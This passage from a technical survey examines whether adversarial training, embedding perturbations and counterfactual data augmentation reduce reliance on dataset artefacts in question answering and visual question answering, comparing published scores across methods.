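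Another reply is that one round is not enough. If workers overuse some pattern in the first round, a model trained on their questions can learn it, and workers in the next round then have to break that pattern to fool the new model. Repeated rounds could remove artefacts that a single round introduces. Kaushik and colleagues cite two encouraging results from other tasks. Dinan and colleagues found that offensive language detectors trained over successive rounds were harder for people to fool than those trained on ordinary data. Nie and colleagues found that accuracy on adversarial examples in natural language inference rose over three rounds, and that mixing these examples with the original training data also improved accuracy on the original test. Neither result shows whether repeated rounds would remove the disadvantage on naturally collected question answering datasets. Testing this would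 require an equal number of ordinary questions collected in each round.

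## Does training against an adversary network or perturbed inputs help?

Researchers can also change the training objective instead of the training questions. One way is to train the model against a second network, the adversary, which penalises it for keeping information it should not need. Another is to shift the model's inputs slightly in whichever direction most increases its error. Neither method has reliably raised accuracy on naturally collected out-of-distribution questions. In visual question answering, adversaries have produced large gains on VQA-CP, but mainly on yes/no questions and sometimes with heavy losses elsewhere.

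### Hiding which dataset a question came from

Domain-adversarial training discourages a model from learning features that differ between datasets. Lee, Kim and Park (2019), in *Domain-agnostic Question-Answering with Adversarial Training*, describe the system that entered the MRQA competition as "Adv. Train". BERT turns the question and passage into vectors, one of which, h, summarises the whole input. A second network, the discriminator, receives h and predicts which of the six training datasets the example came from. Training alternates between two updates:

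1. Change the discriminator's parameters to minimise the average of −log D(correct dataset | h), where D is the probability it gives to each dataset.
2. Change BERT's parameters to minimise

   question answering error + λ · KL(U ‖ D).

U gives each dataset a probability of 1/6. The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far D is from U, and is 0 when the discriminator gives all six datasets equal probability because it cannot distinguish them. Lee and colleagues got their best results with λ = 0.01.

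The average gain over the larger BERT baseline was only 0.4 F1, but the scores Fisch and colleagues list for each dataset changed by much more.

| Dataset | BERT-Large baseline | With discriminator | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 53.6 | 58.8 | +5.2 |
| TextbookQA | 53.2 | 58.0 | +4.8 |
| QAMR | 67.4 | 71.7 | +4.3 |
| DuoRC | 55.1 | 57.3 | +2.2 |
| RACE | 41.4 | 42.8 | +1.4 |
| DROP | 43.5 | 43.8 | +0.3 |
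| RelationExtraction | 84.7 | 84.9 | +0.2 |
| BioProcess | 63.6 | 62.9 | −0.7 |
| MCTest | 72.2 | 70.9 | −1.3 |
| ComplexWebQ | 59.1 | 56.9 | −2.2 |
| QAST | 80.8 | 77.8 | −3.0 |
| BioASQ | 66.6 | 60.5 | −6.1 |

With the smaller BERT, average F1 on the six development datasets rose from 54.6 to 56.1, but exact match rose only from 43.9 to 44.1. Lee and colleagues used the same six datasets to choose their best model, which may have inflated its scores. They also used a different software implementation from the organisers, and the baseline scores in their table match the organisers' official ones, so part of the difference may come from the software.

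A later paper, *QAGAN* (Shrivastava and Wang, 2022), had less favourable results with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. When the model was trained on all six MRQA training datasets, adding a discriminator lowered F1 on each of the six development datasets, and the average fell from 45.8 to 44.8. The paper reports a 5.6% relative improvement in F1 in a separate experiment with three out-of-distribution datasets, but that model also had a new output layer and was fine-tuned on 127 examples from each dataset. With the original output layer and no fine-tuning on those examples, the discriminator lowered F1 from 48.3 to about 47.

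The discriminator did seem to change the vectors as intended. When Shrivastava and Wang plotted them in two dimensions, the datasets formed separate clusters after ordinary fine-tuning and overlapping clusters after adversarial training. But making the datasets harder to tell apart was not enough to improve the answers.

One reason may be that the discriminator penalises only differences between the training datasets. Suppose there are two datasets of equal size and h records whether the passage contains exactly one date. If 60% of the examples in each dataset have such a passage, the feature does not help the discriminator tell the datasets apart. The penalty is 0, and BERT can go on answering "when" questions by picking the only date. If the shares are 90% in one dataset and 30% in the other, a passage with one date comes from the first with probability 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%, and training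 discourages BERT from recording the feature.

Artefacts such as word matching occur in most extractive datasets, so training against a discriminator may leave them largely intact. It can also remove useful information. For instance, the vocabulary of news reports helps to identify NewsQA examples, but a model may need it to answer questions about news.

The discriminator does not receive the answers as input, either. If a cue is equally common in two datasets but points to the right answer in only one, the penalty is still 0. In terms of the bound that Ben-David and colleagues discuss, a discriminator can reduce the distance between the input distributions of the training datasets, but not others. It may also raise the lowest error that a single rule can achieve across those datasets, if BERT discards information the rule needs.

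The design of Lee and colleagues also has a gap, because the discriminator receives only the summary vector, while the output layer selects the answer using the vectors of individual words. Those word vectors could still contain cues specific to one dataset. Shrivastava and Wang gave the discriminator all the vectors, but this did not improve accuracy.

### An adversary that cannot see the image

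In visual question answering, researchers know which artefact they want to remove. Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018), in *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, attached a small question-only network to an ordinary model. The model's question encoder turns the question into a vector q, and the question-only network predicts the answer from q without the image. If it succeeds, q contains the language prior. The two parts have opposing objectives:

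question-only network: minimise L_Q

main model: minimise L_VQA − λ_Q · L_Q.

L_Q and L_VQA are the two networks' errors, and λ_Q sets the strength of the penalty. Gradient reversal allows both networks to be trained at once. Normally, a network computes its error and passes a gradient backwards through its layers to determine how each parameter should change to reduce that error. Here the gradient passes through the question-only network as usual but changes sign before it reaches the question encoder. The same update therefore trains the question-only network to use q better and trains the encoder to make q less useful to that network.

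If λ_Q is too large, q loses even the information that "What color" calls for a colour. Expecting "blue" when asked the colour of the sky is reasonable, provided that the image can change the prediction. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards the model for becoming more certain after it receives the image:

difference of entropies = H(answer | question) − H(answer | question and image).

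H is entropy, as in the learned-mixin's penalty. For example, if the model gives "blue" and "grey" a probability of 0.5 each from the question alone, the entropy is 1 bit. If adding the image changes these to 0.1 and 0.9, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, a difference of 0.53. Only the question encoder learns from this term, because the other parts of the model could otherwise produce very confident predictions without using the image better.

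They tested both additions on the Stacked Attention Network and the stronger UpDown model.

| Model | VQA-CP v2 | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked Attention Network | 25.0% | 52.4% |
| With adversary | 27.2% | 52.2% |
| With entropy term | 25.8% | 52.4% |
| With both | 33.3% | 52.3% |
| UpDown | 39.7% | 63.5% |
| With adversary | 40.1% | 60.5% |
| With entropy term | 40.4% | 63.4% |
| With both | 41.2% | 62.8% |

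The combination helped the weaker model much more. On VQA-CP v1, where the priors are stronger, it raised the Stacked Attention Network's accuracy from 26.9% to 43.4%, but accuracy on the ordinary VQA v1 test fell from 55.9% to 52.2%. UpDown's overall gain on VQA-CP v2 was small. Its accuracy rose from 42.3% to 65.5% on yes/no questions but fell from 46.1% to 35.5% on questions whose answers are neither yes/no nor a number. These results are somewhat optimistic because VQA-CP has no validation set, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues reported the settings that performed best on the test set.

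They also measured directly how much q revealed about the answer. A question-only network reached 24.8% accuracy on the VQA-CP v2 training questions with q from the ordinary Stacked Attention Network, and 13.9% with q from the version with both additions. This is better evidence of a weaker language prior than the accuracy gains are, but it does not distinguish the prior from legitimate information about what kind of answer the question requires.

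### Which questions improved

In *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering*, Grand and Belinkov (2019) re-examined the method using Pythia, an implementation of UpDown. They trained without the entropy term and set aside 10% of the VQA-CP training questions to measure in-distribution accuracy.

| Model | VQA-CP v1 test | Held-out v1 training questions | VQA-CP v2 test | Held-out v2 training questions |
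|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 37.9% | 65.8% | 38.8% | 67.8% |
| With adversary | 45.7% | 46.9% | 36.3% | 50.6% |
| With adversary introduced gradually | 44.1% | 46.5% | 42.3% | 56.9% |

The best model on VQA-CP v1 gained 7.8 points on the test set and lost 18.9 on in-distribution questions. Retraining on the ordinary VQA datasets gave similar losses. Ramakrishnan and colleagues had found losses of less than 4 points even without the entropy term. Grand and Belinkov could not fully explain the discrepancy, but suggest that implementation details may be responsible. In their runs on VQA-CP v1, settings that did better on the test set tended to do worse on the held-out questions.

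Training was also unstable, because the reversed gradients work against the question encoder's ordinary updates. When Grand and Belinkov made the penalty too strong, many runs failed to converge. On VQA-CP v2, no setting beat the baseline until they kept the penalty off for the first 2,000 steps and increased it gradually over the next 4,000. A delayed penalty did not help on VQA-CP v1, possibly because the baseline learns that dataset's stronger priors before the penalty takes effect.

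They then compared the two models on VQA-CP v1 by the opening words of the question:

| Opening words | Number of questions | Baseline | With adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a | 6,501 | 16.8% | 93.4% |
| Does the | 3,525 | 24.0% | 94.3% |
| Are the | 5,037 | 25.0% | 87.1% |
| Is this | 13,063 | 77.0% | 64.9% |
| What color is the | 4,418 | 47.7% | 21.4% |
| What kind of | 3,141 | 51.4% | 35.5% |

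Yes/no questions account for the entire gain. Accuracy on them rose by 35.1 points, while accuracy fell by 1.0 point on number questions and 15.7 points on all others. In the training set, about 90% of questions that begin "Is there a" have the answer "no". Grand and Belinkov take the high yes/no score as a sign that the model has partly learned to answer without relying on this prior. But the test set reverses the prior, so a model could also score well on these questions by usually answering "yes".

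The new errors suggest that the adversary removed too much information about the question. Asked which animal was in a picture, the model answered "beach". It also failed to use the fact that mustard is usually yellow, and it focused on a parrot's bright orange feathers instead of the part of the image that the question was about. Naming the most striking thing in an image regardless of the question is another shortcut. Grand and Belinkov propose applying the penalty mostly to the first few words of the question, which carry much of the prior.

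### Newer adversaries

Some recent systems use the adversary differently. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering*, use a generator that produces artificial image features and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. This helps to train a separate bias model, which they combine with the main one. Their full system, IOG-VQA, scored 60.2% on VQA-CP v2, compared with 39.9% for UpDown. It also avoided the usual loss on the ordinary test, VQA v2, where it scored 63.9%, compared with 63.5% for UpDown.

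Little of this improvement clearly comes from the adversary. The system already scored 56.4% on VQA-CP v2 without the adversary or a step in which the model learns to imitate two other networks. Adding only the adversary raised this to 56.8%. Adding it after the imitation step raised accuracy from 57.2% to 60.2%, mostly because accuracy on number questions rose from 24.8% to 42.7%.

The same study lists published scores for other methods built on UpDown. A version of the learned-mixin, the ensemble method of Clark and colleagues, scored 52.5% on VQA-CP v2, compared with 41.2% for the question-only adversary with the entropy term. The learned-mixin gained more out of distribution but lost more in distribution, scoring 56.4% on VQA v2 compared with the adversary's 62.8%.

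Another recent method, *QIRL* (2025), generates images that have little to do with the question and trains the model to judge whether a question and an image belong together. It doesn't use a question-only adversary.

A question-only adversary cannot detect a bias that comes from the image. In *Variational and Decomposed method for Mitigating Bimodal Bias*, Zhao and Jiang (2026) argue that the bias in counting questions comes from the image, whereas the bias in other questions comes mainly from language. They therefore model bias using both the image and the question. The earlier results, in which question-only adversaries changed accuracy on number questions by only a few points, fit this account but support it only weakly, because counting is hard for many models anyway.

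### Perturbing word embeddings

A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a vector called an embedding. Changing a word in a text can easily change the correct answer, but researchers can shift its embedding by a tiny amount and assume that the answer stays the same. They then train the model to perform well even under the worst such shift:

minimise over θ: the average of max L(f(X + δ), y), where the maximum is over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

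Here X contains the embeddings of the input, y is the correct answer, f is the model with parameters θ, and L is its error. The perturbation δ can be no larger than ε.

Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, approximate it:

1. Start with a small random δ.
2. Compute how the error changes with δ and with the model's parameters. Save the gradient for the parameters.
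3. Move δ a fixed distance in the direction that most increases the error. If it is now larger than ε, shrink it back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times, then update the parameters once, using the average of the saved gradients.

The standard procedure uses only the final perturbation to update the model. FreeLB also uses all the intermediate ones, with almost no extra computation.

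This kind of training often lowers image-recognition accuracy on unaltered images, but it tends to help slightly in language tasks. FreeLB raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the ARC school science questions from 84.1% to 84.8% on the easy set and from 64.4% to 65.4% on the hard one. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose from 77.6% to 78.8% on development questions, but the test score was only 0.1 points above RoBERTa's published result. FreeLB also made models more stable on three other language tasks, where the worst perturbation Zhu and colleagues could find typically increased the error by 23% to 59% as much as it did after ordinary training. All of these accuracy tests were in-distribution.

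*Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2019) used a simpler version that takes a single step and trains on both the original and the perturbed embeddings. The best model raised BERT's F1 on SQuAD's development set from 91.4 to 92.4, partly because of additional SQuAD 2.0 data. The method mostly helped with examples that contained more rare words, and did little to defend against artificial adversarial examples. *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2021) introduced a variant that learns separate perturbations for passage words and question words, which improved results further.

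Small perturbations leave most artefacts in place. In the 2019 experiments on SQuAD, the perturbation was 1% of the size of the original embeddings. After such a change, the answer is still in the same sentence, the passage still repeats the question's words, and the date nearest "St. Kazimierz Church" is still the right one. A model can therefore follow a shortcut and still have a low error under every permitted perturbation. Breaking the shortcut requires a larger change, such as the extra sentence in Jia and Liang's attack.

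Zhu and colleagues argue that their adversary is stronger than one that edits text, because it can produce embeddings that match no real word. It can move an input in more directions, but the limit on the perturbation's size keeps the input close to the original example. A model's stability under small changes to SQuAD questions is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle, for example, questions about Amazon reviews. In a much larger comparison, Awadalla and colleagues found no noticeable robustness gain from FreeLB or RXF, a related method.

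## Does data augmentation break the artefacts?

Data augmentation can weaken a model's reliance on a spurious cue if the new examples change how often the cue and the answer occur together. Rewording existing examples usually leaves that link in place and has done little to improve out-of-distribution accuracy. Counterfactual augmentation changes either the cue or the answer and keeps the other fixed. It has produced large gains in visual question answering, but mostly on VQA-CP, and someone usually has to know which cue to target.

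### Translating text and back

*QANet* (2018) applied back-translation to question answering. Back-translation paraphrases text by translating it into another language and back. For example, Shrivastava and Wang used German to turn "a tiny girl the size of the old woman's thumb" into "a little girl the size of the thumb of the old woman".

In *An Exploration of Data Augmentation and Sampling Techniques for Domain-Agnostic Question Answering*, Apple's MRQA team paraphrased both questions and passages. If the original answer no longer appeared in the new passage, they looked for the span whose first and last words were spelled most like the answer's, and dropped the question if nothing was close enough. They also tried paraphrasing difficult examples more often, counting an example as more difficult the lower their best model's F1 on it.

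Adding paraphrases lowered XLNet's average F1 on the six development datasets it had not trained on. The average was 68.1 without paraphrases and between 65.6 and 67.5 with them, across the twelve methods the team reported. Concentrating on the hardest examples gave the worst average. A smaller BERT model improved slightly with paraphrases. The team suspects that XLNet already handled paraphrases well and that the six training datasets supplied enough variety. The small changes to wording in *Generalized but not Robust?* also had almost no effect on new datasets.

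If artefacts are the problem, neither result is surprising, because back-translation and small perturbations of the embeddings usually leave the artefacts in place. Paraphrasing the question alone may reduce its word overlap with the passage, but only by accident.

### Generated questions can strengthen word overlap

Questions generated to augment a dataset can contain the same artefacts as the generator's training data. Shinoda and colleagues (2021) found that four generators trained on SQuAD all produced questions that shared more words with the passage than SQuAD's own questions do. For a passage about the iPod, one generator produced "The iPod has been accepted as what kind of device?", which had an overlap of 0.64, compared with 0.29 for the human question. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that scoring generators on how closely their output matches SQuAD's questions encourages this copying.

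To create questions with less overlap, they then took the words that a question shared with its passage and replaced them with random synonyms from a dictionary database. They kept the new question only if the overlap fell. The method changed "What is heresy mainly at odds with?" to "What is heterodoxy mainly at odds with?", but it also produced ungrammatical questions such as "How many text file remain classified?"

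The table gives exact match for the smaller BERT model. Low overlap means at most 0.3.

| Added questions | Development, low overlap | Development, high overlap | Test, low overlap | Test, high overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 | 80.7 | 70.9 | 73.2 |
| HarvestingQG, 1.2 million | 70.3 | 80.1 | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| SemanticQG, 1.2 million | 70.5 | 81.7 | 71.7 | 74.4 |
| InfoHCVAE, 824,000 | 72.1 | 81.8 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
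| VQAG, 432,000 | 73.3 | 81.9 | 71.6 | 73.8 |
| Synonym replacement, 70,000 | 73.5 | 80.3 | 73.6 | 73.1 |

SemanticQG widened the gap between high-overlap and low-overlap questions on the development set from 8.4 points to 11.3. Synonym replacement narrowed it to 6.8, and on the test set it turned a gap of 2.3 points into a slight advantage for low-overlap questions. The results for synonym replacement are direct evidence of lower prediction bias, but the overall averages imply only about 500 low-overlap questions in the development set and 800 in the test set, so a difference of a point or two could be due to chance.

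With the larger BERT, synonym replacement raised test accuracy on low-overlap questions by only 0.5 points and lowered it on the other, easier questions by 1.4. The gap between the two groups therefore narrowed mostly because the model did worse on the easier questions. All the questions came from SQuAD, so the experiment does not show whether accuracy would improve on another dataset.

The four generators were recurrent networks. Newer ones may copy less, as may generators trained partly on adversarial questions.

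### Why changing the cue works

Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, formalise counterfactual augmentation for text classification. In their model, each text X has a label Y and an attribute C, such as its author's style. The relevant content, X*, is the part of the text that depends on the label but not on the attribute. The link between C and Y may change arbitrarily in deployment, but everything else stays fixed.

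Suppose a dataset has yes/no questions about passages, and a passage usually repeats the question's wording when the answer is "yes". The augmentation adds a second version of each example with the same answer but the opposite level of word overlap.

| Word overlap | "Yes" before | "No" before | "Yes" after | "No" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 45 | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| Low | 5 | 45 | 50 | 50 |

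Before augmentation, a model could answer 90% of the questions correctly from overlap alone. Afterwards, relying on overlap gives the right answer only half the time, so learning this rule no longer reduces the training error. Paraphrases that preserved the overlap would instead double both the questions the rule gets right and those it gets wrong, so it would still be right 90% of the time.

Changing the answer and keeping the cue can produce the same balance. If each passage were edited to flip its answer but keep its overlap, the counts after augmentation would match those in the table. Entity substitution in open-domain question answering works similarly.

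With N examples and K possible values of the attribute, Feder and colleagues minimise

(1 / NK) Σᵢ Σ_c L(h(xᵢ(c)), yᵢ),

where xᵢ(c) is example i rewritten so that its attribute is c, h is the classifier and L is its error. If the rewriting is perfect, this amounts to training on a distribution in which C and Y are independent. The best classifier for that distribution uses only X*. Feder and colleagues prove that it has the lowest worst-case error over all the distributions they allow, and that its accuracy is the same on each of them. The proof assumes that the text fully reveals X*.

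A simpler alternative is to reweight the existing examples by

weight = p(Y) · p(C) / p(Y, C).

In the invented dataset, each common example gets a weight of 0.25 / 0.45, or 0.56, and each counterexample gets 0.25 / 0.05, or 5. The ten counterexamples then carry half the total weight, so any oddities among them have a large effect on training. Reweighting therefore needs more data as the correlation gets stronger. Counterfactual augmentation avoids this problem but depends on the quality of the edits. With probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier's error on the balanced distribution is at most

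its error on the augmented data + √(log(1/δ) / N) + D + λ.

D is the average distance between the edited texts and what real texts with the new attribute would look like. λ is the extra error from choosing the best classifier for the edited texts instead of the real ones. Better edits reduce both terms.

Feder and colleagues tested counterfactual augmentation on hospital notes and restaurant reviews, not on question answering. In one test, they made mentions of food a misleading cue to a review's rating. When the cue stopped working, ordinary training gave 64% accuracy, reweighting gave 68%, and counterfactual augmentation gave 75%. Simply asking a language model to write more examples gave 62%, worse than adding no examples.

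The theory is harder to apply to question answering than to reviews. Shuffling sentences easily changes an answer's position, but it is hard to reduce word overlap without changing a question's meaning. Synonym replacement is a rough attempt at this.

### Masking the important objects and words

In visual question answering, researchers have mostly kept the cue and changed the answer. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering*, did this by hiding the part of the input that justifies the original answer. For a picture of a man in a green tie and the question "What color is the man's tie?", their method, CSS, works as follows:

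1. List the objects in the image whose names are closest in meaning to the nouns in the question and answer.
2. Estimate how much each one contributes to the model's probability for "green", by measuring how the probability changes with small changes to the object's vector.
3. Select the objects that contribute most (here, the tie), and remove them from the image.
4. Give the model only the removed objects and the question. If "green" is among its top few answers, assume that these objects contained the evidence, and remove "green" from the correct answers for the altered image.
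5. Train on both versions.

The altered example may have no correct answer, and only trains the model not to answer "green". A model that answers "green" based on the words "What color" alone now gets it wrong. CSS can also keep the image and mask the most important word in the question, leaving the opening words intact. It chooses between the two kinds of masking at random for each example.

The table shows accuracy on VQA-CP v2. RUBi is another debiasing method that uses a question-only model.

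| Training method | Without CSS | With CSS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary UpDown | 39.7% | 41.2% |
| Bias product | 39.9% | 48.3% |
| RUBi | 45.2% | 46.7% |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 52.5% | 59.0% |

CSS therefore helped little by itself but much more when combined with two of the debiasing methods. Adding it to the learned-mixin lowered accuracy on the ordinary VQA v2 test from 61.6% to 59.9%, while ordinary UpDown scored 63.5%. Chen and colleagues highlight that the accuracy gap between the two benchmarks shrank from 9.2 points to 1.0, but 1.7 points of that reduction came from the lower accuracy on VQA v2.

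They also measured whether the model used the right parts of the input. Removing an important noun from the question lowered its confidence in correct answers by 6.0 points after ordinary training, 7.4 with the learned-mixin and 9.0 with both the learned-mixin and CSS. The objects that influenced the answer most were also more closely related to the question. This second measure is less independent because it uses the same similarity scores CSS uses to choose which objects to mask.

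### Editing images and questions

Gokhale, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *MUTANT*, made edits that usually have a definite new answer. They generated about 680,000 examples from the VQA-CP v2 training set:

- Removing objects (160,000 examples): a program deletes some of the objects mentioned in the question and fills in the background. If it removes one of three people, the answer to "How many people are there?" changes from "three" to "two". A yes/no answer changes only if every relevant object disappears.
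- Changing colours (31,000): the program inverts an object's colour and updates the answer, even if the result is unrealistic.
- Negating questions (238,000): "Is the lady holding the baby?" becomes "Is the lady not holding the baby?", and "yes" becomes "no".
- Replacing words (147,000): "Is the cat holding the baby?" also has the answer "no".
- Masking words (105,000): if "umbrella" is missing from "What color is the umbrella?", the model has to answer only with the category "color".

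They also changed the training objective in three ways. The model learned to match each input to a vector representing the meaning of its answer, and to identify which answers were possible for each type of question. For each pair of original and edited examples, it also had to make its two predictions about as similar as the two correct answers:

consistency error = |cos(a, a′) − cos(p, p′)|.

Here a and a′ are the vectors of the correct answers, p and p′ are the vectors of the predicted answers, and cos measures the similarity between two vectors. If the correct answer changes from "two" to "one", the model is penalised for predicting "two" both times.

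| Training | UpDown, VQA-CP v2 | LXMERT, VQA-CP v2 | UpDown, VQA v2 | LXMERT, VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.7% | 46.2% | 63.5% | 74.2% |
| Edited examples added | 50.2% | 59.7% | – | – |
| Edited examples and new objectives | 61.7% | 69.5% | 62.6% | 70.2% |

The edited examples alone account for roughly half of each gain on VQA-CP. For UpDown, they raised accuracy by 19.2 points on yes/no questions and 23.9 on number questions, but only 4.1 on other questions. This may be partly because yes/no answers are easy to flip. If 90% of the training answers to a type of question are "no", adding a flipped version of each example balances the answers, which is bound to help on a test set where most answers are "yes".

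Gokhale and colleagues did not use the test set's answer distribution when making the edits. They also tested their best VQA-CP-trained model on ordinary VQA v2 questions without retraining it. It scored 67.6%, so it had not simply learned to give the opposite of the usual answer. This is stronger evidence than a VQA-CP score alone, especially since many researchers report results from the training epoch that did best on the VQA-CP test set, a practice that *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* calls flawed.

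### Newer data-based methods

Another way to discourage a model from answering without the image is to pair the question with an unrelated image and train the model not to give the original answer. Earlier methods picked the image at random, so a question about a cat could still be paired with another image of a cat. *QIRL* instead generates a less relevant image. A diffusion model describes the original image, an editing program changes the description as much as possible, and the diffusion model generates an image from the new description.

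*Rethinking Data Augmentation for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2022) takes a different approach, KDDAug, which pairs questions and images more loosely and gets the answers from several trained models. The table lists published scores for these methods with UpDown, as *QIRL* reports them.

| Method | VQA-CP v2 | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 39.7% | 63.5% |
| Random images | 57.6% | 63.7% |
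| KDDAug | 60.2% | 62.9% |
| MUTANT | 61.7% | 62.6% |
| QIRL | 61.7% | 64.9% |

Most of the gain came from using unrelated images at all, and generating them added about 4 points on VQA-CP. QIRL is also the only method here that clearly improved the VQA v2 score. The KDDAug paper reports gains on both benchmarks, but the method's VQA v2 score is slightly below the baseline in this table, perhaps because the paper used a different baseline. As with MUTANT, QIRL's gains on VQA-CP were much larger on yes/no questions (46.6 points) and number questions (39.7) than on other questions (5.4).

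QIRL can also abstain when the question and image seem unrelated. The study reports 65.0% on VQA-CP with this feature, but this score counts every abstention as correct, even though the test questions have answers. A model that always abstained would score 100%. The scores in the table are more informative because they use the standard measure.

### Blanking out the question

Shah, Gupta and Roth (2020), in *What do we expect from Multiple-choice QA Systems?*, applied a similar idea to text. They used RoBERTa on RACE and on two sets of multiple-choice science questions, QASC and ARISTO. For each option, they made extra training examples by blanking out the question, the option or the supporting text, or replacing it with another, and labelled all these examples as wrong. They also trained the model to judge each option separately instead of choosing the best one.

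| Test condition | ARISTO | RACE | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.3% → 75.8% | 84.8% → 83.9% | 85.2% → 82.6% |
| No question | 55.3% → 35.4% | 62.8% → 12.4% | 34.3% → 12.3% |
| No supporting text | 63.8% → 42.4% | 49.1% → 20.6% | 55.8% → 34.7% |
| Misleading option | 25.4% → 55.5% | 45.8% → 72.4% | 7.9% → 38.0% |

The new training lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.9 to 2.6 points and greatly reduced the model's ability to answer without the question. However, the retrained model scored only 12.4% on RACE without the question, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. It may still have identified the likely answer but learned to avoid it when the question was missing. In that case, the low score would not show that the model had stopped using the cue when the question was present.

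The last row is better evidence. Shah and colleagues replaced a wrong option with a copy of the question, and replaced that option's supporting text with ten more copies of the question. A model that relies on word matching should be more likely to choose this option. The training data contained no examples of this kind, yet accuracy rose by 26.6 to 30.1 points. The training objective also changed, so the augmentation may not account for the whole gain.

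### Changing the cue at test time

Augmentation can also take place after training. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, edit each test input to give it every possible value of the cue, then average the model's predictions:

f(x) = Σ_s w_s · M(x with cue s),

where M is the model's probability for one of two labels and w_s is the weight for each version. This requires no retraining or labelled data.

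Under assumptions close to those of Feder and colleagues, the log-odds of the model's prediction are the sum of two parts:

log-odds from the relevant content + log [p(s | Y = 1) / p(s | Y = 0)].

In the invented yes/no dataset, the second part is log(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2, when overlap is high, and −2.2 when it is low. Suppose the content alone makes "yes" 62% likely, a log-odds of 0.5. The model then gives "yes" a probability of 94% with high overlap and 15% with low overlap. The average of the two is about 55%, whichever version the user supplied.

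That average no longer depends on the cue, but it is closer to 50% than it should be. Matton and colleagues prove that it still ranks examples in the right order for any fixed weights. Under stricter conditions, weights derived from the model's own probability for each edited text recover the correct 62%. Their full method, Select-CTTA, checks for signs that these conditions fail and uses equal weights if it finds any.

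The experiments used language models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters and two tasks. In one, the models judged whether a mathematical solution was correct, and the spurious cue was the user's stated opinion of it. In the other, they distinguished attorneys from paralegals in biographies, and the cue was gender. The fine-tuning data linked the cue to the label in 95% of the relevant cases, and the test data reversed the link. Each score is the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

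| Task and fine-tuning | Unedited input | Select-CTTA | Fine-tuned on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, whole text | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics, label only | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Occupation, whole text | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Occupation, label only | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Mathematics, no fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.61 | – |
| Occupation, no fine-tuning | 0.76 | 0.79 | – |

Select-CTTA removed most of the damage and sometimes matched training on balanced data. It still requires users to know the cue and its possible values, and to edit the cue without changing anything else. Replacing a stated opinion is easy, but changing the word overlap in a reading comprehension passage without altering anything else would be much harder. Neither task involved choosing a span or answering a question about an image.

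### Do the remedies add up?

*Improving Domain Generalization for Question Answering*, a Stanford student project by Chang, Sheng and Flores, found that augmentation and multi-task learning each helped on their own but not together. Fine-tuned DistilBERT had an out-of-distribution F1 of 48.1 on development data. A mixture of synonym replacement, word swaps, back-translation and training in order of passage length raised this to 51.6. Alternating question answering with a task of predicting masked words raised it to 51.4. Using both approaches lowered it to 47.3.

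This evidence is weak because the model was small and the augmentation included some training examples from the target datasets. On the final test set, the combination scored 59.7, compared with 60.2 for augmentation alone and 59.3 for multi-task training alone, so it was not clearly worse than either.

The evidence from visual question answering is stronger because several studies have combined a data-based method with the same debiasing method, the learned-mixin with penalty. The table gives UpDown's accuracy on VQA-CP v2.

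| Data-based method | Data-based method alone | Learned-mixin alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSS | 41.2% | 52.5% | 59.0% |
| KDDAug | 60.2% | 52.2% | 59.5% |
| QIRL | 61.7% | 52.2% | 60.0% |
| MUTANT | 61.7% | 52.5% | 55.4% |

Combining CSS with the learned-mixin raised accuracy by more than the sum of their separate gains, but adding the learned-mixin to the other three methods lowered their accuracy. MUTANT lost 6.3 points with UpDown and 5.7 with LXMERT. With UpDown, its accuracy rose by 2.1 points on yes/no questions but fell by about 10 points on both number questions and all other questions.

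Gokhale and colleagues suggest that the learned-mixin removes useful links between questions and answers along with the spurious ones. The useful links include which answers are possible for each type of question, which MUTANT deliberately teaches. CSS may leave more for the learned-mixin to correct, because examples labelled only "not green" do not show the model which answer is right.

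## Does a better out-of-distribution score mean less reliance on artefacts?

A better out-of-distribution score is weak evidence that a model relies less on artefacts. Among models that differ in size or pretraining, those with higher scores usually rely less on artefacts. But when researchers apply a remedy to a single model, its score can rise while its reliance on artefacts increases, or the reverse. Mikula and colleagues showed this for reading comprehension by measuring both in the same models. In visual question answering, some methods that are useless in practice score as well on VQA-CP as serious remedies.

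### Measuring prediction bias

Mikula and colleagues measured reliance on one suspected shortcut at a time, using the 10,570 questions in SQuAD's validation set:

1. Compute a number for each question that shows how well the shortcut fits it. For word distance, this is the number of words between the answer and the nearest question word in the passage.
2. Split the questions at a threshold. For word distance, the threshold was seven words, which left 1,651 questions in the harder group.
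3. Draw 800 questions at random from each group, compute the model's exact match on them, and repeat this 100 times.
4. For each group, find the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. Then compute

   prediction bias = max(0, lower bound for the better group − upper bound for the worse group).

They chose the thresholds that gave the largest bias for BERT.

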